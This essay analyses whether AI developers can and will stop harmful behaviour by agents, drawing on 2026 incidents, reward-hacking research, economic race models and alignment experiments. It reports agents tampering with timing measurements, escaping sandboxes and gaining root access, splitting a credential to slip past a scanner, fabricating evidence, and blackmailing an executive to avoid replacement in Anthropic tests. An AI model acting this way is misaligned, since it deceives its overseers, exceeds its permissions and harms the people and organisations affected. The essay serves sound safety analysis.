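# Whether AI developers can and will stop harmful behaviour in deployed agents

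## What counts as harmful behaviour in an agent, and what a developer can do about it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a code shell or an email account. Agents sometimes cheat on the task, exceed their permissions or give a false account of what they did. Do the companies that build them have enough reason to stop this, and do they know how? By July 2026, safety researchers had been publishing warnings based on simulations for more than a year, and critics had dismissed the simulations as contrived. That month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within weeks, Anthropic disclosed three attacks by its Claude models on other organisations' systems, and Meta disclosed one by one of its models (*Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*, in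 the newsletter Understanding AI). In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

Harmful behaviour here means an agent's own acts outside what its user or developer authorised, or its false account of them. The developer is the company that trains the model inside the agent, not the customer who uses it. An agent is deployed when a customer or the developer's own staff put it to real work; an agent in training or under test is not deployed. Most of the 2026 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, arose in training, testing or internal use, and many of the attacking models ran with their usual cybersecurity guardrails off. Understanding AI adds that the public versions would almost certainly refuse a request for such an attack. That is reassuring about misuse, where a person orders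 the harm, but less reassuring about harmful behaviour as defined here, because nobody asked for the attack on Hugging Face.

Cheating is the most familiar form of harmful behaviour. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to make a piece of code run faster and scored it on the measured time. In one attempt, o3 tampered with the measurement so that it could record any duration. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a 2025 essay, describes this case and many like it.

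*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an agent that exceeded its permissions during an internal evaluation. Staff had told the agent to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the public benchmark it was working on told participants to post to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The agent spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the outside internet, and posted to GitHub. OpenAI has also disclosed a case of misreporting, in which an agent that could not find a source for its answer uploaded a file to the internet and then presented the file as evidence, according to the Macedonian site Denar.mk in *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*.

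### How training produces these habits

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning (RL). The model makes several attempts at a task, and a grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the model to make what it did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. But the score is only a proxy for what the developer wants. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the examples of user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing tests as a proxy for working code. Researchers say a model is reward hacking when it gets a high score in a way the task's author did not intend.

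Suppose the task is to write a function that counts the days between two dates, and the grader runs it on three pairs of dates. The model makes eight attempts. Five fail. Two do the calendar arithmetic properly. The last does no arithmetic at all: the model has read the test file, and its function returns the three expected numbers. The grader gives 1 to each of the three attempts that pass and 0 to the others. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common RL algorithm, the push that each attempt receives is

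push = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The average here is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so every passing attempt gets a push of about +1.29 and every failing one about −0.77. The fake is reinforced as strongly as the honest solutions. If the task is so hard that no honest attempt passes, the fake is the only success in eight, the average falls to 0.125, and the fake's push rises to about +2.65. If the fake had failed too, all eight scores would be equal and the model would learn nothing from the task. Undetected cheating is therefore reinforced most strongly on tasks that are too hard, or that nobody can solve as written.

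Researchers can observe reward hacking during training by running two graders at once. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trains four small open models on 1,461 programming problems. A leaky grader supplies the reward, while a strict one checks the same programs without affecting training. The gap between the two pass rates shows how much of the apparent success is false. A commercial developer would find this harder, because if it had a strict grader for every task, it would already be using it to supply the reward.

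OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes two cases from training. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to write files into the place where the original was stored, copied the answer exactly and received a positive reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, through an interface that could not set the time. It gave itself root access, which is full control of the machine, changed the timestamp and was also rewarded. The second case is more worrying because the task could not be completed by permitted means, so training reinforced a break-in. OpenAI found that both kinds of behaviour became more common over training runs that contributed to the Hugging Face incident. It also points out that developers often want agents to find clever shortcuts, which makes it hard to separate harmful behaviour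 from useful ingenuity.

RL also encourages persistence, because an agent that gives up on a difficult task usually scores nothing. Earlier OpenAI models stopped and returned to the user when the sandbox blocked them, but the one that posted to GitHub kept looking for a way around the restrictions.

A habit can also spread beyond the tasks in which a model learned it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the clearest case, a harmless one. A grader meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT happened to give higher scores to metaphors with goblins and gremlins. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy setting as with it, although the reward applied only to the Nerdy setting. A harmful habit, such as reading the test file,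 could presumably spread in the same way.

### What a developer can do about it

A developer has roughly six options, which differ in cost and in whether they remove the tendency or only contain it. A developer can tell which by taking the measure away and seeing whether the behaviour returns. OpenAI used both kinds against its models' habit of mentioning goblins. To remove the cause, it retired the Nerdy personality, dropped the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it still had the habit, so OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to Codex, its coding agent. It also published a command that strips the instruction out, for users who want the creatures back.

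Developers can address harmful behaviour at its source by correcting the graders and tasks used in training. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes an example from one of Alibaba's coding models. The team had removed later fixes from the code histories the model could read and cut network access for tasks that did not need it. The model still fetched ready-made solutions in 4.32% of attempts, and 72% of those attempts passed the tests, compared with 60% overall. The team then added a monitor that reads the whole record of an attempt and reduces the reward when it finds a shortcut. On three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, the share of tasks the model solved with a flagged shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

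That is an unusually good result, since the developer ends up with a better product. I would not take the 0.56% at face value, though, because "clean" means only that the monitor flagged nothing, so any shortcut it misses also counts as clean.

Stronger models find new shortcuts, so the team also has to review fresh attempts after each stretch of training and extend the monitor's list. *HACKTRACE* (2026), which proposes a cheaper monitor of this kind, adds that training should penalise failed attempts at cheating as well as successful ones. OpenAI claims to have patched the "vast majority" of the reward hacks it has observed, but concedes that some still slip through, especially as its RL tasks grow more complex and its models more capable. It also tries to fix faulty tasks, but the scale of its training runs, unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations make it difficult to ensure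 that every problem can be solved in the intended way.

Retraining a model on new examples and RL tasks that discourage a harmful behaviour can at least partly remove the tendency. Anthropic's Siren test puts agents in deliberately weak simulated sandboxes with something useful just outside. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 broke the rules in 25.8% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7% and the newest models in 0.6 to 1.6%. One of the test's creators thinks extra training may be a main reason for the drop. Retraining takes computing power and time. Peta Masters of King's College London, cited by Denar.mk, calls retraining from scratch extremely expensive, and a developer may prefer to save larger changes for its next model.

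Retraining carries two further risks. It may suppress only the cheating that graders can see, which is the quick fix that the 2025 essay on reward hacking warns against. It may also have side effects. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts, which it never ran, to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspects that this behaviour grew out of training against prompt injection (hostile instructions planted in text that an agent reads), as Hindustan Times reported in *‘Significant loss of control’*.

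Safeguards are added around a model and don't change its tendencies. They include filters, a second model that reviews risky actions, and the system prompt, a standing set of instructions that an agent receives before its task. They can be very effective for their cost. In the Siren test, recent Claude models tried or looked beyond the sandbox in 21–32% of scenarios, but in about 2% or less when a system prompt described the sandbox and its rules. But an agent can work around a safeguard. During internal use at OpenAI, a scanner detected a login credential and blocked an agent, which then split the credential in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them when it needed them. Monitoring also takes more computing power than a paragraph of instructions. OpenAI's own figure, given in SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*, is roughly 20% of the computing power used by the models being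 monitored. False alarms also interrupt users.

A developer can also restrict what the agent can access or who can use it, which contains the behaviour for as long as the restrictions work. OpenAI restricted who could use its long-running model. It paused internal access, retrained the model, added monitoring and then restored access for some staff. Restrictions can also make an agent less useful, since an agent with no network connection cannot do work that needs one.

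A developer that withdraws a model, or withholds it from release, loses revenue and perhaps customers. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, not because of misconduct, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Withholding a dangerous model keeps it from the public, but the developer still runs it. The main driver of the Hugging Face intrusion was a research model that no customer could use, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

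Of the options, slowing development sets a company back the most, especially if its competitors carry on. A pause doesn't change the model, but it gives the developer time for the other measures. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that the company paused certain frontier training for two weeks after the incident and held back a large RL run until 28 August. Anthropic once promised to pause if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but it dropped the promise in February 2026, citing what would happen if one developer stopped alone.

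### Willing or able

When a behaviour persists, the developer may lack the will or the technique to stop it, or both. The table shows what an observer would expect to see in each case.

| | Able to stop the behaviour | Not able to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **Willing** | Rates fall from model to model, in outsiders' tests and in real use. The company pays even for fixes that its customers would never notice. | The company spends, pauses and discloses. Known behaviours become rarer, but new ones keep turning up, and staff call the problem open. |
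| **Not willing** | A working remedy exists, and the company leaves it out where it costs speed or money. Fixes follow headlines. | The company measures little, publishes less and keeps releasing. Rates stay flat or climb. |

A developer's willingness to stop a harmful behaviour depends on what it would have to give up, so the same company can belong in different rows for different behaviours. It may work hard to stop cheating that ruins a customer's code but neglect external costs, meaning harm to people who are neither the developer nor its customers.

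It is hard to tell from outside whether a developer is unable or unwilling to stop harmful behaviour. "It's not something you can solve overnight," said Kai Chen, who runs OpenAI's alignment research team, in NASCUS's *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A company would say that whether it had tried and found no solution or had spent too little on finding one. Comparing developers helps somewhat. On a test by the security company Gray Swan, reward hacking ran from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати*. So a developer can achieve a low rate, at least on the test's 25 scenarios, but the results don't show whether Google lacks the method or the motive to do so.

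Evidence about motive has to come from other sources. Economic argument can identify the harms that a profit-seeking company would pay to prevent, but it can't show that any company did pay. That argument depends partly on whether neglect has ever cost a developer anything, which legal cases and customers' responses can show. Company documents and staff testimony are the closest evidence of how decisions were made, but most of the people who produce them have an interest in how the company's conduct is portrayed. These sources are most credible when they go against that interest, as when OpenAI concedes that its own training rewarded break-ins.

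On whether developers can stop harmful behaviour, controlled experiments give the best evidence of cause, because researchers can change one factor and hold the rest constant. But a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Observing deployed agents avoids much of that problem and shows how often the behaviour still occurs after a fix (the residual rate), though it seldom shows why.

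Case histories help answer both questions because they show what a company tried, in what order, and what it gave up to do so. They depend heavily on how much access investigators have to the company. The three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, two from METR (2026) and one from the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, had six days on OpenAI's premises and focused on one week in July. Redwood Research notes that the investigation's scope did not include checking the claims in OpenAI's own report.

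## When profit favours a fix and when it does not

People outside a company can still work out which fixes would be profitable. The optimistic view is that most would be, because a disobedient agent is hard to sell. A business that uses an agent to process invoices wants it to do the job, stay within its permissions and report truthfully. If the agent deletes records, leaks personal data or invents results, the business loses money and can go to another supplier. On this view, developers will either solve the problem or try very hard and visibly fail, in which case customers will keep agents away from sensitive work. The argument applies even if the problem is hard to solve, as long as customers notice when things go wrong.

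One commenter on *ceselder's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, thinks that alignment (getting an AI system to do what its users and developers intend) is probably the biggest bottleneck on the commercial use of agents. Developers also have their own reason to care, because cheating makes models less usable and is one of the things holding back further reinforcement learning, according to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*. A developer that spends more computing power on tasks whose graders can be cheated is partly training the model to cheat better.

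Haydn Belfield's article *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe* (2023) argues that GPT-4's most remarkable gains over earlier models were in safety, rather than in the reasoning and coding that most observers noticed, and that these gains gave OpenAI a competitive advantage. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* says the company spent more than six months on safety work between the end of training and public release, so the example shows that a company will sometimes delay a finished product to make it safer. But GPT-4 mostly answered questions in a chat window, where users could see a bad answer, whereas an agent does much of its work out of sight.

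Leopold Aschenbrenner made a broader version of the argument in *Want to win the AGI race?* in March 2023. He expects pressure from the press, employees, boards and governments as well as from buyers. He compares this to covid, when society hardly seemed to be paying attention in February 2020 and America was in lockdown a few weeks later. He expects the response to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to be just as clumsy and just as intense. A developer would then be unable to release its most powerful models without a convincing solution to alignment. He thinks a solution would be extremely valuable even if alignment turned out to be a big barrier to release in only half of the possible futures. He also makes a more mundane argument, which fits today's agents better, that no company could put a model to work across the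 economy if it couldn't stop the model from breaking the law.

### Buyers punish only what they can detect

Customers can't punish misconduct they never discover, and they have little reason to punish it if it doesn't harm them. For example, an agent might figure out how a bank's fraud filter works and secretly arrange its user's payments to get past it. The user would see only that every payment clears, and would probably recommend the agent to a friend.

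Less dramatic failures are also easy to miss. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes sloppy work and overselling, mainly by Anthropic's models. The writer often gives them tasks that are very difficult or hard to check, and suspects this makes the problems more common, more visible or both. A customer with similar tasks but less time to check the results might pay for the same work and be satisfied with it.

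Commercial pressure can even favour a quick fix that only hides the cheating, because customers reward it as readily as a real fix and it may well cost less.

One counterargument is that misconduct is hard to hide across thousands of customers. Only one of them needs to catch the agent and publish the evidence, and outside testers such as Gray Swan already compare models. Models sold today also don't change as they are used, so a tester can give one the same task a thousand times. And developers use their own agents to write code and do research, so bad work harms them as well as their customers.

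This is a good reply for misconduct that leaves a trace, such as a deleted file or a program that fails in use. It is much weaker for advice or research whose quality nobody can judge for years. It would be weaker still if agents began to learn on the job, because testers would no longer be examining the system that customers use. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody can prevent bad behaviour they can't detect. His example is a model that proposes 100,000 lines of code too complicated for people to understand.

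### Some of the harm falls on outsiders

Even a perfectly informed customer may not care about damage that somebody else suffers. In the fraud-filter example, the loss falls on the bank, which isn't paying for the agent. Markets have a poor record of preventing harm to third parties. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites recommendation algorithms and addictive content, which spread widely despite healthy competition among their suppliers.

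Even a harm that does fall on customers reaches the developer only in part. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that put a chatbot on their websites. The chatbot sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancellations, and the agency bears the damage to its reputation or the penalty. The developer first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates a fee, decides whether to add safety training of its own, and competes for customers. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

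cost = a + b ÷ (safety data)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the penalty for imperfect training, and β measures how quickly more data reduces that penalty. Under these assumptions, the developer pays nothing for accidents but still has a motive to prevent them, because agencies will pay more for a safer chatbot.

The developer has to bargain for that extra money and gets only part of it, so it may spend less on safety than would be best for the industry as a whole. In that case the agencies would collectively be willing to pay for more safety, but each negotiates alone, so the money never reaches the developer. The agencies, however, generally spend more on their own safety training than would maximise the industry's joint profit, because having fewer accidents gives an agency lower costs than its rivals.

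Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and the paper's main welfare measure does not directly count harm to consumers from accidents. But if a developer can underinvest in preventing harm to the businesses that pay it, it presumably has even less reason to prevent harm to people who have no dealings with it.

Outsiders can push the cost back onto developers through publicity, politics, fines and insurers' demands. Governments can also set a minimum safety standard, although economists disagree about how well a low standard would work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that makes a general system and specialists that adapt it, and finds that a weak minimum can backfire. Tsoy, who models competition and bargaining directly, finds no such effect. In that model, minimum standards increase safety investment, but a very strict standard may drive the developer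 out of the market.

The public pressure Aschenbrenner describes is the most promising of these forces for a large and visible harm, but it applies mainly to releases. A company doesn't need the public's confidence for training, testing or internal use, where most of the 2026 incidents occurred.

### Customers pay for persistence

Both of those objections concern harm that customers miss or ignore, but customers also like the trait that causes some of the trouble. They buy agents to get past obstacles such as a missing library, a broken link or an unhelpful error message, and an agent that gives up at the first one is of little use to them. The agent that broke out of its sandbox to post on GitHub was also getting past an obstacle.

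The same 2025 essay on reward hacking notes that many hacks come after the model has tried and failed to do the task normally. METR, for example, asked OpenAI's o1-preview to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. After a few failed attempts, o1-preview changed the script so that it copied a reference model and added random noise to make it look as if training had happened. A less persistent model might have stopped and said it had failed. That would have been more honest, but a customer comparing success rates would have counted it only as a failure.

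A developer that makes its agent more cautious may therefore lose sales. The Redwood Research post cites some people as saying that sloppiness and overselling are less of a problem in OpenAI's Codex, but that Codex is also less competent on vaguely specified or hard-to-check tasks. This is hearsay and doesn't show that one difference causes the other, but it illustrates a choice customers might face, and plenty of them would choose competence.

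An agent can be both persistent and restrained, just as a good contractor will try ten ways to free a stuck window without climbing through the neighbour's. Customers want agents with both traits, and developers can sometimes build them, as Alibaba's Qwen team did by penalising shortcuts.

I don't think this removes the conflict entirely, because permissions are often unclear. When a careful agent isn't sure whether it may use a credential, it stops to ask, and its user has to answer. Over a long task, these interruptions use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. Formal work can leave out this lost time. Tsoy, for example, assumes that more safety training never makes a model less useful, because developers can mix in data that preserves its other skills. That seems reasonable for toxic language but is doubtful for overreach, where the same habit may be both useful and harmful.

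### A company that delays alone falls behind

Some fixes take time, and a company's rivals may use that time to overtake it. Justin Cappos of New York University made this point about the Hugging Face attack. NYU's *What Went Wrong* reports his view that competitive pressure leaves companies with little incentive to impose safety controls unilaterally, which he called "the fundamental dilemma".

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known model of such a race in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. A winner that has skimped may cause a disaster instead of collecting the prize. Each team chooses the level of caution that serves it best, given what the others are doing. The main result is that more teams and more hostility between them can make disaster more likely,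 especially when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. More surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the pressure. Three AI companies each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A company that gets there earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. But faster research leaves less time to learn about safety, which raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three companies. A company accepts another month of delay only if

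V ÷ N ≥ r + κπ(N − 1) ÷ N

V is the reduction in cumulative risk from a month's delay, and N is the number of companies. The company counts only its own share of V because its caution also protects its rivals. On the right, r is the ordinary cost of waiting a month for its profits. The last term is the loss from falling behind, where κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning and π is the prize's share of everything at stake.

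With Gan's values, r is 0.25% a month, and falling behind the other companies adds another 2.5%. Each of the three companies counts only a third of the benefit, so a month's delay has to reduce the risk by about 8.3 percentage points of cumulative hazard before any of them accepts it. If a common rule slowed all three equally, none would fall behind and together they would count the whole benefit, so a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough.

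The racing companies get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, the other two reduce research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%. This reduction is 27% of the one the common rule achieves.

These figures rest on assumed values and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chooses κ so that the companies spend half of their computing power on research. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a race, not how strong it is. It also leaves revenue from customers out of each company's payoff, and so excludes the pressure on which the optimistic argument depends. The comparison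 between acting alone and acting together still holds despite these limits, but the size of the difference depends on the chosen values.

More safety work does not necessarily solve the problem either. When Gan requires every company to raise safety research from 5% of computing power to 25%, the companies respond by racing faster, and the risk falls only to 53.6%. Gan has doubts about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for the same reason. The accord, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, provides for controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

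A race can also tempt people to take risks when they would bear the whole loss themselves. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies compete for at least five rounds, and nine on average. In each round, a company moves forward by 1 if it chooses Safe and by 1.5 if it chooses Unsafe. Each Unsafe choice adds to that company's own chance of losing everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment with the same two choices. Players responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose Unsafe. The result suggests that making companies pay for the damage they cause would not be enough to stop a race, though executives may behave differently from players in a simple game.

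Many fixes cause little delay. A developer can add a paragraph to a system prompt in an afternoon, so competition is a poor excuse for leaving it out. Competition is a more plausible reason for not retraining a model or pausing a large training run, which would cause longer delays.

Rivals can sometimes slow down together without a formal rule. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that advance their capabilities while safety improves at a fixed rate. If capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk disaster. When the risk, the speed of safety progress and the firms' current earnings are low, racing is the only equilibrium in the simplest class of strategies, meaning the only outcome in which neither firm would gain by changing its strategy alone. When they are high, the only equilibrium is a slower pace. In between, either is possible, so each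 firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

A slower pace is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities from each other for a while. Fudenberg and Koh's companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also relies on each firm seeing at once when the other stops, and on each trusting the other to be rational. This seems to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in whose model information increases the danger. The results probably differ because the teams in that model choose once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep responding to each other. Real developers are more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms.

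Neither result is very reassuring about everyday misconduct, though. The firms slow down because they fear a shared disaster, and an agent that fakes a test result doesn't threaten to ruin the whole industry. If the logic carries over, companies might slow down together to avoid a catastrophe but keep racing despite smaller harms. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes the outcome of such a race, in which every company invests less in safety than it would like and their relative positions stay much the same.

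### A rule for when a company fixes

All four objections fit into one comparison. A profit-seeking company fixes a harmful behaviour when

share of the harm it bears × harm avoided > cost of the fix + cost of delay

The share is low when outsiders suffer the harm, when customers don't notice it, or when bargaining stops the developer from charging for a safer product. The cost of the fix includes any sales lost because the agent has become less persistent. The cost of delay comes mostly from falling behind rivals. The table below uses invented numbers, say in millions of dollars. The harm avoided is always 200 and the fix costs 60.

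| Situation | Share borne | Gain to the company | Cost to the company | Does it fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent hurts outsiders, and the fix causes no delay | 25% | 50 | 60 | No |
| The agent hurts customers, and the fix causes no delay | 80% | 160 | 60 | Yes |
| The agent hurts customers, and rivals carry on during the delay | 80% | 160 | 60 + 120 = 180 | No |
| The agent hurts customers, and all rivals delay too | 80% | 160 | 60 | Yes |

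Without a race, the company fixes a harmful behaviour if it bears more than 30% of the harm. A race raises that threshold to 90%, which few companies would ever reach. For society, the fix is worth making in every row, because it prevents 200 of harm and costs 60. The extra 120 that the company loses in a race is mostly not a loss to society, because its rivals gain it.

An agreement to delay together helps in the third row but not in the first. In the first row, neither the company nor its rivals have a reason to spend 60 to save themselves 50, whatever the others do. The fix would become worthwhile only if it cost less or the company bore more of the harm. Detection matters just as much. If customers noticed so little of the damage that the company bore only 25% of it, the second row would become like the first.

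The rule also assumes that the fix works. Suppose the company in the second row has only a one-in-four chance of success. The expected harm avoided falls to 50, the company's share of that is 40, and spending 60 on the fix is no longer profitable. The company would look unwilling to outsiders, but it lacks a reliable technique. Better methods can therefore change a company's incentives even if its competitors, customers and legal position stay the same.

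### What the rule predicts

Developers will probably first fix behaviour that customers notice quickly and that costs little to remove. Likely examples are faking test results and deleting files. Cheating also spoils the developer's own training, which is another reason to fix it early. False reports will probably take longer to fix where the work is hard to check. Developers will probably be slowest to fix overreach that hurts outsiders, leaves little trace and stops only if the agent gives up sooner or the company delays a release.

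The rule also predicts that a company will act faster after a public scandal, because publicity raises the share of the harm it bears, and that it will add a quick safeguard before it retrains a model. A company that is behind in the race should be less willing to wait than one that is comfortably ahead.

Later evidence could prove this wrong. If a developer repeatedly paid for slow, expensive fixes to harms that only outsiders suffered, before anyone had complained, profit would not explain its conduct. Profit would also fail to explain why a harm that customers can see and hate persists from one model to the next, even though taking the time to fix it would not help any rival. The company would have every reason to fix such a harm, so the most likely explanation would be that it doesn't know how.

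## What experiments show about training harmful tendencies out

Researchers can partly test whether developers know how to remove a harmful tendency. They measure how often a model misbehaves in staged situations, train it, and measure again. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers have published several such experiments since September 2025, and in most of them at least one method made the behaviour much rarer. The experiments show less clearly whether the behaviour would also become rarer outside the tests.

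### A written rule and what it leaves behind

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported an attempt to stop two models from acting covertly, such as by lying, withholding information, secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes the method. The researchers wrote a set of principles, such as "no covert actions", and trained the models to reason about them before acting. They also trained the models on ordinary requests that should be accepted, so that the models wouldn't become too cautious to be useful.

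The models were o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI has since replaced. In more than 180 test environments that went well beyond the situations used in training, o3's rate of covert acts fell from 13.0% to 0.4% and o4-mini's from 8.7% to 0.3%. This roughly thirtyfold fall is good evidence that a developer can suppress this behaviour when it tries. But in some of the remaining cases, the models quoted the rules correctly in their reasoning and broke them anyway, or misquoted them to justify the deception.

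A residual rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but agents do a great many tasks. Suppose, for simplicity, that the rates applied to every task.

| Rate of covert acts | Tasks | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1 million | 130,000 |
| 0.4% | 1 million | 4,000 |
| 0.04% | 10 million | 4,000 |

In the last row, the developer has cut the rate by another factor of ten, but its customers have given its agents ten times as much work, so the number of cases hasn't changed. A single heavy user also faces a higher risk than the per-task rate. If each task carries an independent 0.4% risk, the chance of at least one covert act is 33% over 100 tasks and 98% over 1,000 (1 − 0.996^n for n tasks).

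These numbers would overstate the problem if most real work offered no temptation, because the researchers designed the tests to provoke misconduct. A better estimate would be

cases = tasks × share of tasks that offer a temptation × rate of giving in

At a failure rate of 0.4%, a million tasks would produce 4,000 cases of harmful behaviour if every task resembled the tests, but only 40 if one in a hundred did. Experiments measure only how often agents misbehave when a task tempts them to. Finding the share of tempting tasks requires looking at what agents do at work, and even then a count of cases would give a small lie the same weight as a deleted database.

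### Models that recognise a test

Tests may understate how often models act covertly. In the OpenAI and Apollo study, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and the training made such remarks more explicit. Covert acts became more common when the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning and less common when they added them. Suspecting a test therefore made the models behave better, which may explain some of the fall in covert acts from 13% to 0.4%.

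The same difficulty affects the best-known test of misconduct by agents, which Anthropic ran on 16 models from several developers in 2025. Each model played an agent that handled a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. In the main version, its instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. It then read that the company was abandoning that goal, that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that this executive was having an affair. Anthropic wrote the scenario to make blackmail look like the only way to protect the goal.

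Over 100 runs each, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive 96% of the time, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so 80% of the time. No model resorted to blackmail when Anthropic removed both the threat and the conflict of goals. A direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Opus 4's rate only to 37%. The system prompt had a much stronger effect on newer Claude models in the Siren test.

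Anthropic also asked Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether the situation was real. In 500 runs of a version with the threat of replacement, the model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it wrote that the situation was a test. Anthropic warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, so the gap is only suggestive. But if a later model had the same tendencies and called every scenario a test, its measured blackmail rate would be 6.5%, and the developer might wrongly think that its training had worked.

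*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic researchers later suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of evaluation awareness, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. So the model had scored zero partly because it recognised the test. But most of the improvement over the previous model, Sonnet 4, which had blackmailed in 79% of runs in 2025, was probably real, at least in this scenario, unless the suppression missed much of the awareness.

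### Fixing a test and fixing a tendency

Even an improvement that isn't caused by evaluation awareness may be narrow. Training may stop a model from blackmailing executives who are about to replace it, but not from forging records, sabotaging rivals or doing similar things that nobody thought to test. Developers can't tell from the blackmail test whether they have fixed the broader tendency, because the model scores zero either way.

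*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared training a model on examples of good behaviour with training it on examples that also explain the reasons for that behaviour. Before this training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing a colleague for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests, in which the assistant always resisted the temptation, reduced the rate only to 15%. Using examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons for resisting instead reduced the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data of this kind reduced it to about 1%.

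Training on near-copies of the tests did not reduce misconduct in broader audits, despite its apparent success. Kutasov and colleagues call the approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

The researchers' best alternative looked much less like the tests, because the user faced the ethical dilemma rather than the AI, and the assistant gave careful advice. Training on this material matched the improvement from the larger set of near-copies with one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better in a broader assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, which is Anthropic's written account of how the model should think and behave. When the researchers left out this step, the rate went back up to 19%.

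A perfect score on a behaviour test is hard to interpret without knowing how the model was trained. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's public summary of the research. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on near-copies of the test, but later models were not. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, yet it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

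The original problem arose because nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chat conversations without tools, although the company was also selling the models as agents. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations made the model improve faster on the tests, even though it never needed to use the tools. This failure therefore owed more to a gap in the training than to the limits of known techniques, and Anthropic reduced the problem within a few model generations after investigating it.

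### New scenarios, new failures

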